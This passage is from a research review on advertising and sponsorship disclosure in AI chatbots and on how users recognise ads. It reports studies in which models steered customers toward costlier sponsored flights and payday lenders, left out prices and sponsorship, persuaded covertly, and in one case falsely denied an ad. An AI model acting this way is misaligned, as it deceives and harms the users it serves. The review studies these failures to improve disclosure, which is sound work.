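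The second choice is a better measure of understanding. Of the people in the three persuasion groups who had first kept their book, about one in six gave it up after the explanation, compared with about one in thirteen in the search group. The drop in the labeled group was practically the same as in the groups that had no label. If people had already learned everything that mattered to them from the warning and the label, the explanation should have changed fewer minds.

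So the label probably left out something that people cared about. The explanation was an unusually full intent disclosure, because it revealed that the researchers had set the chatbot up to persuade. Someone could have understood "Sponsored" and still not have known that. But in the labeled group, only 23 people switched from the book to the dollar and 3 switched the other way, which is too few to show whether the label reduced the drop by a point or two.

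The researchers asked participants not to look up the books on the web, which favored the assistant. Zomato's users, by contrast, could check a restaurant with one tap. But the sponsored books were chosen at random. A real advertiser could pay to promote a book only to people likely to enjoy it, which would make the promotion more effective and harder to suspect.

### Whether models go along with a sponsor, and say so

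Salvi and colleagues instructed the models to persuade. In the two groups where the model had to keep its aim secret, the instructions also said that participants had agreed to be deceived. The experiment therefore shows what the models can do, but provides little evidence of how they would behave in an ordinary product if the company running it made a milder request.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested milder requests on 23 models. They set each one up as a flight-booking assistant and suggested that it prioritize certain airlines, but left it free to ignore the suggestion. It then had to recommend one of two flights to a simulated customer. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other.

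Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the best-known models, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. A customer can't detect this difference without seeing what other customers are told.

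In another test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway. When they did, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and its sponsorship 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights in the answers, so checking the facts wouldn't have helped the customer discover an undisclosed sponsorship.

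Models that promoted sponsored flights less did not necessarily disclose sponsorship more often. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight less often than the other leading models and almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the customer had asked for. But when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it didn't disclose the sponsorship about 98% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted sponsored flights constantly but failed to disclose the sponsorship in only about 37% of cases. For a company that wants sponsorship disclosed, having the software automatically add a visible label is safer than relying on the model.

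When instructed to put the customer first, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. Ten models were also instructed to promote a sponsored payday lender only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. When a customer in financial trouble asked for advice, nine of them recommended the lender in at least 60% of trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

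Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The replication by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, suggests that the pattern isn't limited to these models. Ten downloadable models, most of them released later, recommended the expensive flight in 47% of trials on average, with a range from 17% to 81%, and promoted the payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials.

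The replication also shows how much these percentages depend on the way answers are judged. Both teams used a language model as the judge. When Maier and colleagues gave the same answers to three different judges, the share that counted as recommending the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%. Concealment was even harder to measure. An early version of their software put it at 3%, because the judge saw the word "sponsoring" in the model's private reasoning and counted this as telling the customer. After this was fixed, the downloadable models concealed the sponsorship in 72% of the cases where they brought up a sponsored flight. The general finding that models often don't disclose sponsorship still holds, but small differences between models are not reliable.

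### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested what a customer could do about the assistant's steering. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message and changed nothing else.

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten downloadable models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
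| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table can help customers who don't recognize commercial content. Customers must suspect that an assistant has sponsors before they would tell it to disregard them, but they can ask for a table every time out of habit, without suspecting anything. Since the bookshop experiment suggests that most people don't become suspicious, this habit could protect more of them than getting better at spotting ads. In one comparison, the company's own safeguard, an instruction to serve only the customer, cut GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table cut them to zero.

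It isn't clear how much the table helped, because the most effective request also told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked nearly as well. When two flights have similar schedules, the instruction nearly determines the answer. Other purchases are harder to reduce to price. People rarely choose a novel that way, and someone buying a purifier has to weigh noise against filter costs. Without a simple rule, the assistant would have more room to favor its sponsor.

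The assistant can also steer a table, because it decides which purifiers and features to include. A table with a column for night-time noise but none for filter prices would favor the Halden's maker. The sponsors' request in these tests was also mild. If an operator ordered its assistant to push a product, as Salvi and colleagues did, the assistant might fill in the table to favor that product. Nobody has yet tested the request for a table with real shoppers, or on a model with firm orders to sell.

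## Which disclosures and placements help in a conversation

Asking for a neutral table protects only customers who think to ask. Everyone else depends on what the assistant discloses and where it puts the ad. Most chatbot experiments so far tested only one disclosure, so they can show that it fell short but not what would have worked better. Two studies from the second half of 2026 make direct comparisons, one of different notices and the other of different ad positions.

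### Naming the system or naming its aim

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a government policy. Each person got one of 60 policies, chosen because an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade about them. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after chatting for two to six rounds. The bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

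A control group saw no notice. A second group saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat, which said that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. A banner above and below the messages repeated this. The third group's card also disclosed the bot's intent. It named the policy, said the bot was instructed to change the reader's opinion without saying so, and quoted some of the instructions word for word. This group's banner also stated the bot's aim.

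| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the policy | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Remembered the notice they saw | – | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Remembered a notice they didn't see | 29.5% (AI label) | 1.4% (intent disclosure) | – |
| Openly disagreed with the bot in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

Almost everyone remembered the AI label, but it made no difference to how much the bot influenced them. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about two points in either direction. The label probably added no new information, since 98% of the control group also knew they had been talking to an AI. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* reports a similar result from a randomized experiment with 1,500 Americans, which tested similar labels on written policy messages.

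A "Sponsored" label on a purifier recommendation may still be useful, because a shopper who knows that the assistant is an AI may not know that Halden is paying for the recommendation.

Measuring recall requires a control group because some people remember notices they never saw. In the raw figures, more people recalled the AI label than the intent disclosure. Subtracting the false memories reverses the order, with about 68 percentage points for the AI label and 78 for the intent disclosure. The order changes because few people falsely remembered the intent disclosure, which quotes the chatbot's instructions.

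### How far the intent disclosure can be trusted

The intent disclosure cut persuasion roughly in half, and the estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies. The server received no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the bot couldn't adjust its arguments and the difference must come from the notice.

It is harder to say which part of the notice made it effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it as a package of the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal the aim. The instruction to conceal is probably the most alarming part, and a shop that disclosed its aim would presumably stop telling the assistant to hide it. A commercial notice might then say only that the assistant has instructions to recommend the Halden, which could be much less effective.

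Some of the drop could be embarrassment, since people who had just read that a chatbot would try to change their opinion may have been reluctant to admit, a few minutes later, that it had. However, the third group also argued back more during the chat, which is harder to explain by embarrassment.

A disclosure can make a bot less persuasive without improving people's understanding. If the bot's facts were correct, someone who dismissed them because of the notice ended up less well informed. Three questions about whether and how the bot had tried to influence the person came closest to measuring understanding. On a seven-point scale, answers averaged about 4.5 with the AI label and 5.2 with the intent disclosure. The improvement was clear, but modest for people who had just seen the bot's instructions.

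People who saw the intent disclosure also rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organizations that use them. The AI label had no such effect. A company free to choose between the two would therefore have good reason to pick the AI label, which doesn't work, much as publishers have reason to prefer vague labels on sponsored articles.

Participants also had to complete two rounds of chat and saw the notice in only one conversation. In ordinary use, some people would leave after reading it, and others would stop reading it after seeing it many times.

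### Would it work in a shop?

This result comes from political persuasion and needs a commercial replication, which doesn't seem to exist yet. The nearest test is the labeled group in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The warning that group received was a mild disclosure of intent, and it had a much smaller effect.

Halving the effect of open persuasion would have reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 21 percentage points. The measured drop was 5.7 points, and the largest drop compatible with the data was 15.2. A shift in opinion and a choice of book are different outcomes, but the difference between the expected and measured drops is still too large to dismiss.

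Several explanations are possible. The political card named the exact position the bot would promote and kept people on the page for ten seconds, whereas the bookshop's warning was more general. The bookshop's models also had information about the disclosure and could present it favorably. People may also find it easier to argue about policy, since most adults have heard something about taxes or immigration, but someone looking at an unfamiliar novel has only the assistant's description.

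If the last explanation is the main one, better wording won't help shoppers much, because they will know that the assistant is biased but still have no other information. If the main problem was a vague warning, a shop could quickly reword it. To find out which is the main problem, researchers would need to test the more specific notice on a shopping assistant without giving the model any information about the notice.

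### Where readers want the ad

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested placement. They took 258 real conversations with a chatbot, matched each to an ad of about 25 words, and inserted the ad at four points in the answer. The "front" and "end" positions were the very beginning and the very end. For the other two, software scored every gap between sentences by

cos(before, ad) + cos(ad, after) − 2 cos(before, after),

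where "cos" measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. The score is high where the ad resembles its neighbors and the neighbors don't resemble each other much. The two best gaps became "early" and "late", in order of appearance, so the late position isn't necessarily in the second half of the answer.

Annotators compared two versions of an answer side by side and chose one, or called a tie, on six questions. The questions covered how smoothly the text read, how visible the ad was, how useful the rest of the answer remained, which ad they would click if they had to, which version felt more trustworthy, and which they preferred overall. They compared every pair of ad positions, once with unlabeled ads and once with ads marked "[Sponsored: ...]", for a total of 18,576 judgments.

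Ai and colleagues turned these into scores with a standard model of paired choices. Leaving out a small correction for which version appeared first, the chance that position A beats position B is

v_A ÷ (v_A + v_B + ν√(v_A v_B)),

where v is the score of each position and ν reflects how often people call ties. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 is average. The ratio of two scores gives the odds that one position beats the other.

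| Position of the ad | Visibility, no label | Visibility, labeled | Overall preference, no label | Overall preference, labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.802 | 0.605 | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.209 |
| Late | 0.017 | 0.105 | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| End | 0.136 | 0.091 | 0.281 | 0.364 |

Readers preferred the late position when the ad had no label and the end when it did, but both preferences were fairly mild. With a label, they favored the end over the late position by odds of about 3 to 2, and without one they favored the late position by about 5 to 4. The differences in visibility were much larger. Without a label, the odds that annotators would call a front ad more visible than a late one were about 47 to 1.

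In both conditions, readers most liked the position with the lowest visibility score. Annotators also rated the unlabeled late ad, which was the hardest to see, as the most trustworthy and least manipulative. A company that chose placements by asking users which answer they preferred could end up with unlabeled ads in the middle of the text and sincerely believe that people wanted this.

Low visibility matters less at the end of an answer, because a shopper who stops reading before a labeled ad for the Halden hasn't been misled by it. The problem is people reading an ad without realizing what it is, which is much more likely in the middle of a paragraph. The annotators' preference for labeled ads at the end is therefore reassuring. It also roughly matches how Qiu and Mei describe ChatGPT and Copilot, which place ads below the answer.

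### What LLMAdBench doesn't measure

The annotators knew that both versions contained an ad and were asked to compare them. Their answers show preference and judged visibility, not whether someone asking for advice would recognize the ad unprompted. As a quality check, they also had to say which version put the ad earlier and submit the ad's text, and the researchers replaced any judgment that failed. That check is fairly close to a recognition test, so the share of failures at each position, with and without the label, would be better evidence of recognition than the answers to any of the six questions.

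The better evidence on how position affects recognition comes from the experiment by Liao and colleagues on AI search summaries. People recognized ads inside the summary less often than ads elsewhere, which is consistent with the low visibility of ads in the middle of an answer.

The annotators were also unusual, since they were all students and researchers at universities in three countries. The paper gives their number as 12 in one place and about 30 in another. The scores are very stable across random halves of the conversations, but that doesn't show whether a different group of people would have the same tastes.

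The ad's wording changed along with its position, because a small language model rewrote each ad to suit its surroundings. In one example, an answer about the Booking app presents Expedia as "another travel partner to consider" when the ad is at the end, but as a broader option "with deals across many destinations" when it is near the start. Some of the preference for a position may therefore be a preference for its wording.

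### Asking models instead of people

Language models are cheaper than annotators, so Ai and colleagues tested whether eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could make the same comparisons. The models matched the human answer 44% to 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options.

Part of that shortfall may come from the human answers, since each came from one person and another person might have disagreed. But the models were also inconsistent. When the researchers swapped the two versions on the screen, the models failed to change their answer accordingly in 31% of cases on average, and the most consistent model failed in 24%. Combining the votes of all eight models didn't improve accuracy.

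The models' preferences also differed from people's. Without a label, people preferred ads late in the text, but seven of the eight models still preferred them at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the labeled end position a score of 0.846, compared with 0.364 from people. A much smaller model trained on some of the human answers was more accurate than any of the eight, but it still got only 51% right with labels and 56% without.

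Models are probably an even worse substitute for people in studies of recognition, because a model processes every word of an answer, while a person skimming it on a phone can miss the label.

### Borders, shading and marked words

The evidence for borders and backgrounds comes from settings other than conversations. More prominent labels helped in "The Deceptiveness of sponsored news articles" and "Blurred Lines", but the highlight on Zomato had no detectable effect on what people did.

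These results should apply better to a separate box below an answer than to an ad woven into the answer. But chat answers already use boxes for code, tables, sources and ordinary product cards, so a border alone doesn't identify an ad. Users still have to recognize it mainly by the label inside the box.

The obvious way to disclose an ad woven into an answer is to mark its exact words, as LLMAdBench does with a "[Sponsored: ...]" marker. With the marker, the odds that an early ad would seem more visible than a late one fell from about 47 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Ai and colleagues take this as evidence that labels make ads inside the text easier to identify. They are probably right, but they did not ask anyone to compare a labeled ad with an unlabeled one in the same place.

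Marking an ad is easy if the software writes the answer first and inserts the ad afterwards, as in LLMAdBench, because it can record which words it added. If the model writes the ad and the answer together, a detector has to find the ad before it can be marked. Qiu and Mei cite detectors that do this well for inserted product text, but not for subtler framing.

Marking part of an answer also doesn't disclose any steering in the rest. Qiu and Mei suggest that detecting framing requires comparing the answer with what the model would have written otherwise. The operator is best placed to do this, since it can generate the answer again without the commercial instruction. Showing users both answers would be an unusually honest disclosure, but few operators are likely to volunteer it because it would reveal exactly what the sponsor had paid for.

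### A notice on every turn

A disclosure at the start of a long chat is easy to forget, which is a reason to repeat it. Tang and colleagues repeated their "Sponsored" link, but only about half of the users reported noticing it. The researchers say they weren't trying to find the best design. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept a banner on screen for the whole chat, but both groups with notices also saw a card beforehand, so the experiment can't separate the banner's effect from the card's.

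A notice that appears only on replies with ads is more informative than a permanent banner, because users can also infer from its absence that a reply has no ads. It loses that advantage if ads are too common. When Tang and colleagues ran their software on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, 433 of the replies contained the advertised product. Users would soon stop noticing a label that appeared that often.

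An assistant could also repeat the disclosure in words. Copilot introduces its ads with what Microsoft calls an "ad voice", which explains how the ad relates to the conversation. Users may be less likely to skip a sentence than a small gray tag. But an explanation of why an ad is relevant can easily sound like a recommendation, so the assistant should state that the item is an ad before explaining why the user might like it.

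### Saying it aloud

Voice assistants can't visually separate sponsored content from the rest of an answer, such as by putting a box around it. Google faced this problem years before the current chatbots, when its Assistant began giving spoken recommendations. iTnews' *When it comes to disclosing sponsors, your Google Assistant may be mute* reports that Google executive Philipp Schindler was more interested in ads for devices with a screen nearby, where the company could use the methods it already knew.

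Michelle Cohen, a lawyer in Washington quoted by Search Engine Journal, suggests the spoken disclosure "many of the recommended providers may participate in our referral network". This wording seems unlikely to work well, given the results for "partner content" in news articles. It doesn't mention money, and a listener who hears three plumbers' names can't tell which of them it applies to.

A voice assistant could also read ads in a different voice. *Alexa, Tell Me More! The Effectiveness of Advertisements through Smart Speakers* reports two experiments. In one, changing the speaker made no difference to how well people recognized the advertised brand and product. This result does not show whether a second voice would help people realize they were hearing an ad, because someone can remember a brand and still think the assistant recommended it on merit. The experiments also found that people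 recognized the brand better when they could interact with the ad or when it suited the context, but those features could make an ad sound more like ordinary help.

Other work on voice assistants addresses different questions. Penn State describes an experiment in which 405 people reacted to controls such as choosing the topics of their ads, but it didn't test whether they could recognize an ad. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people talked aloud with a chatbot and learned halfway through that it could use their heart rate and pupil size. They rated it as less persuasive afterwards, but there was no sign that it changed their opinions any less. The disclosure always came at the midpoint, so they may have rated the chatbot lower because they were getting tired of it.

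One advantage of speech is that listeners can't scroll past a disclosure that comes immediately before an ad. But they can't glance back at it, and they need to hear where the ad ends as well as where it starts, so a short cue before and after each ad seems the most sensible design to test.

### Answering "is this an ad?"

Answering truthfully when a user asks about sponsorship would be the most conversational form of disclosure, but there is little evidence on how much it would help. The simulated customers in Wu and colleagues' study never asked about sponsorship, so the study shows that models often didn't volunteer it, but not how they would respond to a direct question. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, one participant did ask and got a misleading denial.

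Telling the model to be honest isn't enough if it has no information about the payment. When the operator's software chooses the ad, it can also pass the model a record of who paid for what.

Requiring assistants to answer truthfully when asked about commercial content is worthwhile, but it would inform only the users who ask, and few did in Tang and colleagues' study. Neither truthful answers nor teaching people to ask better questions can replace a label that people see without asking. Maier and colleagues found that asking for a table worked well for flights, but they single out harmful sponsored products as the exception that user education doesn't cover.

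### The design choices side by side

In the table, the last column says whether the evidence listed comes from a chatbot.

| Design choice | Evidence | Setting | Tested in a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the system is an AI | No meaningful effect on persuasion (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Political persuasion | Yes |
| State the aim and quote the instructions | Halved persuasion (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Political persuasion | Yes, but not a commercial one |
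| Warn users and label each sponsored product | Doubled detection accuracy, with an uncertain effect on choices (Salvi and colleagues) | Shopping for e-books | Yes |
| Small "Sponsored" link on each reply with an ad | 52% reported noticing it and 3% clicked (Tang and colleagues) | General tasks | Yes |
| Labeled ad at the end of the answer | Preferred by readers, but low visibility (Ai and colleagues) | Side-by-side comparison | Chatbot answers, but no live chat |
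| Ad at the front | Most visible and least preferred (Ai and colleagues) | Side-by-side comparison | Chatbot answers, but no live chat |
| Ad inside an AI summary | Recognized less often, even with a disclosure (Liao and colleagues) | Search page | No |
| Border, shading or larger label | Helped recognition in articles and on search pages; a highlight made no detectable difference on Zomato | Articles, search pages and an app | No |
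| Mark the exact words | Narrowed the gap in visibility between positions (Ai and colleagues) | Side-by-side comparison | Chatbot answers, but no live chat |
| Repeat the notice every turn | Used in several experiments, but none compared it with a single notice | Politics, shopping and general tasks | Yes, but not separately |
| Change of voice for a spoken ad | No effect on recognition of the brand; ad recognition not measured (*Alexa, Tell Me More!*) | Smart speakers | Voice assistant only |
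| Truthful reply to "is this an ad?" | Effect on users unknown; one user got a misleading denial (Tang and colleagues) | General tasks | No |

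## What deployed assistants show, and what users say about it

Most of the chatbot experiments tested ads or steering inside an answer. The companies that sell advertising in their assistants say they show labeled ads in a separate box. Users of these products should therefore find commercial content easier to recognize than participants in the experiments did, but there is almost no direct evidence on whether they do.

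The products also change quickly, so any description of them needs a date. OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

### What each assistant shows

As of late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes one ad unit below a response. Only adults on the Free plan or the cheap Go plan may see it. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, lists the unit's parts, including the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. OpenAI says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" the model's responses.

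If so, users should understand a ChatGPT ad differently from the bookshop assistant that Salvi and colleagues built. A shopper who sees a boxed ad for the Halden under a comparison of purifiers should conclude that the maker paid for the ad but had no say in the comparison. Someone who dismisses the comparison because of the ad has recognized the ad but misunderstood what the maker paid for.

Users can't check OpenAI's promise of independent answers by reading them, since a steered answer can look the same as an independent one. Researchers could partly check it, because OpenAI lets people on the Free plan turn ads off in exchange for lower usage limits. They could ask the same questions with ads on and off and count how often advertisers' products come up. This comparison would miss any influence that affected everyone's answers equally.

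Because the systems are kept separate, ChatGPT can't see the ads by default, so a user who asks it whether a box is an ad is asking about something it has no access to. The ad's menu has an "Ask ChatGPT" option that shares the ad with the model, but the menu also offers "Hide ad" and "Report ad", so anyone who opens it has probably already realized that the box is an ad.

Google's ads can appear closer to the text. As of July 2026, Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* says that ads can appear above or below the AI summary in all of the 200-odd markets that have summaries, and inside it in English in 12 countries. Liao and colleagues found that people recognized ads less often inside the summary. The page doesn't give the wording of the label, and it contains no promise like OpenAI's about the answer. It says that Google matches the ads to the content of the summary, which suggests that Google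 generates the summary before choosing the ads.

In Google's example, a person asks why their pool is green and how to clean it. The summary suggests removing debris or vacuuming, and Google can show an ad for pool vacuums. Google advises advertisers to "be the clear next step". Such an ad may well be helpful, but someone following instructions has little reason to wonder whether a company paid for one of them.

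Google also has ads in AI Mode, the version of its search engine that works like a chatbot. That page doesn't cover AI Mode, so it can't show whether the same placements apply there.

The table combines these pages with the official descriptions that Qiu and Mei collected in May 2026.

| Assistant | Where paid content appears | Label or notice | Can payment change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (October) | Below the answer, and in a test during image generation | "Ad" | OpenAI says no |
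| Google AI Overviews (July) | Above, below or inside the summary | Wording not given | Google's page doesn't say |
| Microsoft Copilot (May) | Below the answer | An "ad voice" that explains the link to the conversation | Microsoft describes the ads as separate from the answer |
| Meta AI (May) | No documented ads in the chat | – | Meta discloses no paid ranking |
| Perplexity (May) | None in its product cards | – | Perplexity says no for product cards |
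| Claude (May) | None | – | Anthropic says no |

Copilot selects ads based on the whole conversation in a session, so an ad may relate to something the user wrote ten messages earlier. Explaining why the ad appeared is therefore useful.

Meta AI can help people shop, and Meta may use their chats to personalize ads on its other platforms. Someone who discusses dust allergies with the assistant could see an ad for an air purifier in their feed. They might immediately recognize it as an ad but never connect it to the chat.

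On Perplexity, users may make the opposite mistake and take unpaid content for ads. The service shows product cards that Americans can buy from, but its help page says that advertisers can't pay to appear there. Someone who has learned from ChatGPT that a product picture under an answer is an ad would be wrong about Perplexity. More experienced users may be more likely to make this mistake.

### Promises to carry no ads

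Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant Claude free of ads, days before ads began appearing in ChatGPT. It also mocked OpenAI's plans in a Super Bowl commercial (MacRumors, 2026). The promise rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on responses and product placements that the user didn't ask for. But no company can promise that outsiders won't plant promotional text on the web pages its assistant reads.

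Google has been more cautious about its Gemini app. In January it said that it had no current plans for ads there, according to Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. A month earlier, one of its advertising executives had disputed a report that ads would arrive in 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Having no current plans does not rule out ads later. In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, Forrester doubts that Anthropic's position will last either, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his mind about ads.

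Users who rely on a promise that an assistant will stay ad-free need to notice when that promise ends. After a year without ads, they would have no practice at spotting them in that assistant.

### How ChatGPT's ads changed during 2026

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced on January 16 that it would test ads at the bottom of answers, labeled and separate from the unpaid text. The test began on February 9 for logged-in adults in the United States. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the ads would always be "clearly labeled as sponsored", and its sample screen included a note that ads don't influence answers.

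The first ads matched this description. MediaPost reported that a marketing executive, Ashley Fletcher, had found Expedia ads with the company's icon and a "Sponsored" label. They appeared after his first question, although some people had predicted ads would come only after a longer exchange. The Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body, took screenshots in May and describes the ads as labeled sponsored content outside the main response.

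Search Engine Roundtable reported that the label on ChatGPT's ads changed from "Sponsored" to "Ad" in late June and moved from the upper left corner of the box to the right side of each ad. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026) reported the new word a day after Search Engine Roundtable did. OpenAI's launch post, updated in August, still promises ads "labeled as sponsored", and the company's help page says only that ads are "clearly labeled". But OpenAI's sample screens from October carry the word "Ad", so the change is almost certainly real.

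The new label, "Ad", is probably slightly better than "Sponsored" because it is harder to mistake for general support of ChatGPT. The studies that Eisend and colleagues pooled also support plain wording, although on Zomato the choice between these two words made no detectable difference.

The new position is harder to judge. Someone who reads from the left may reach the headline before the label, or never look to the right. But if a box holds several ads, a label on each ad is clearer than one on the box. OpenAI had just begun testing boxes with more than one advertiser, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Multi-Advertiser Placements & Ads Manager Updates* (2026). This may explain the move. Because the word and the position changed together, comparing clicks before and after wouldn't show which change mattered.

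Other changes have made the ads resemble the conversation more. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads With AI Descriptive Heading* (2026) describes an August test that placed a heading, probably written by AI, directly above the ad. A heading such as "Quiet purifiers for light sleepers" could easily read as the last line of the assistant's own advice. Choi (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24, reported in September that OpenAI would let ad text adapt to the conversation. Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* (2026) reports that by the end of October, automatic changes to ads were on unless the advertiser opted out. Users can spot an ill-fitting ad without a label, so they will depend more on the word "Ad" as OpenAI gets better at matching ads to conversations.

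### Ads while the user waits, and ads that talk

On October 5, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced an ad that appears while ChatGPT makes an image. The ad shows several pictures from one advertiser and disappears when the user's own image is ready. OpenAI's help page mentions only image generation, although *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes the format as advertising in the processing time between prompts, which could suggest that ads will fill every wait.

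Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*, reproduces OpenAI's sample screens, which show a card labeled "Ad" below a picture that is 62% finished. People will probably notice these ads because they have nothing else to look at. Annotators who compared ad positions for Ai and colleagues also judged ads placed before the answer by far the most visible.

Users may notice the pictures without recognizing them as advertising. Someone who has asked for an image of a dinner party and sees photographs of food might briefly take them for drafts. With text answers, an ad at least looks different from what the user asked for. Because the picture ads vanish, a user who becomes suspicious afterwards has to check the ad history in ChatGPT's settings.

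OpenAI has also started testing conversational ads. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, explains that people who click an ad can chat with a "Sponsored Agent" paid for by the business. Choi reports that OpenAI labels this chat as an ad and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier conversation.

A Sponsored Agent is like a sponsored news article in that a single label can truthfully cover everything in it. Users who understand the label know that the agent's remarks about rival products come from a seller. But they have to remember this throughout the conversation, in the app where they normally get independent advice. An agent that freely praises the Halden is less of a problem than a user who recalls the next day that "ChatGPT said the Brisa was noisy" but forgets that the remark came from a seller.

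### What researchers found by collecting the ads

Company pages describe how a product is supposed to work. Researchers can check this with a sock puppet audit, in which they create artificial users and record what the product shows them.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, October 2026) examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. It appears to draw on *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a study the three published with Ro Encarnación in August. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that study's methods and results.

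The researchers created 91 simulated accounts, using neighborhood characteristics to represent people with different incomes and racial or ethnic backgrounds. The accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

Accounts that represented poorer neighborhoods were more likely to receive ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income. If that relationship holds across the whole income range, the odds for a neighborhood with a median income $50,000 higher are about 36% as high (0.98⁵⁰). Because 0.98 is a rounded ratio, the figure could be anywhere from 28% to 47%. There was no significant relationship with race, but the sample was too small to settle that question.

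The researchers can't say why income mattered. Advertisers may have chosen certain audiences, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. The result doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer people, but it could make inadequate labels more harmful. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, readers who recognized sponsored articles were better educated than those who didn't. If the same is true of ChatGPT's ads, and if users with lower incomes have less education, as is usually the case, the people who see the most ads may be the least likely to recognize them.

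Retailers and companies in the information sector placed about 57% of the ads. Most ads promoted the advertiser in general, not a particular product. This should help users recognize the ads, because advice about purifiers is easier to tell apart from an ad for a shop than from an ad for a purifier.

The main finding on labeling is that the ads were "clearly separated" from the text of the response, which supports OpenAI's account of where its ads appear. Communicate Online goes further and concludes that the ads "remain recognisable as advertising", but the audit can't show that because no human users took part. It also can't show whether the answers were independent, which would require comparing them with answers produced without advertising.

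### How often people see ads

Several companies that monitor AI answers have published estimates of how often ChatGPT shows ads. Some of these companies sell marketing services, so they stand to benefit if the subject seems important.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share with an ad |
|---|---|---|
| Writesonic (2026), from prompts it tracks for customers | Responses just before May 26 | 0.03% |
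| The same | Responses on May 26 | 14.1% (47.7% in the US) |
| Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, from an AI marketing firm | More than 401,000 prompts, May 21 to June 8 | About 13% |
| Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, for the search marketing firm SE Ranking | 50,006 commercial prompts in the US, published in August | About 25% |
| cloro's *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study*, from a company that collects AI answers | Responses in the US | 51% |

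In the academic audit, fewer than 3 ads appeared per 100 conversations. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different dates and questions, and people who ask about pool vacuums will see more ads than people who ask about grammar. The jump in May may also reflect a change in who saw ads. The February test covered only logged-in users, but by October OpenAI was also showing ads to people who weren't logged in. Software that didn't log in would have missed the early ads.

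Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that SE Ranking's tests found ads on between 25% and 30% of commercial searches in both ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

For American shoppers, ads are now about as common as in Tang and colleagues' experiment, where roughly two in five replies mentioned a product. Frequent exposure could teach people to recognize the ad boxes or to ignore the label. SE Ranking found that about one ad in seven was on the wrong topic, which still makes those ads easy to spot.

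To count ads, cloro's software distinguishes them from ordinary product mentions by looking for three technical markers in the data behind the page, including the address of the server that delivers the ad. Unpaid recommendations have none of these markers. The software can therefore identify ads reliably without understanding the label, while a person has only the label and the layout. These counts are good evidence that users were exposed to ads, but they don't measure whether users recognized them.

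### What people say about ads in AI answers

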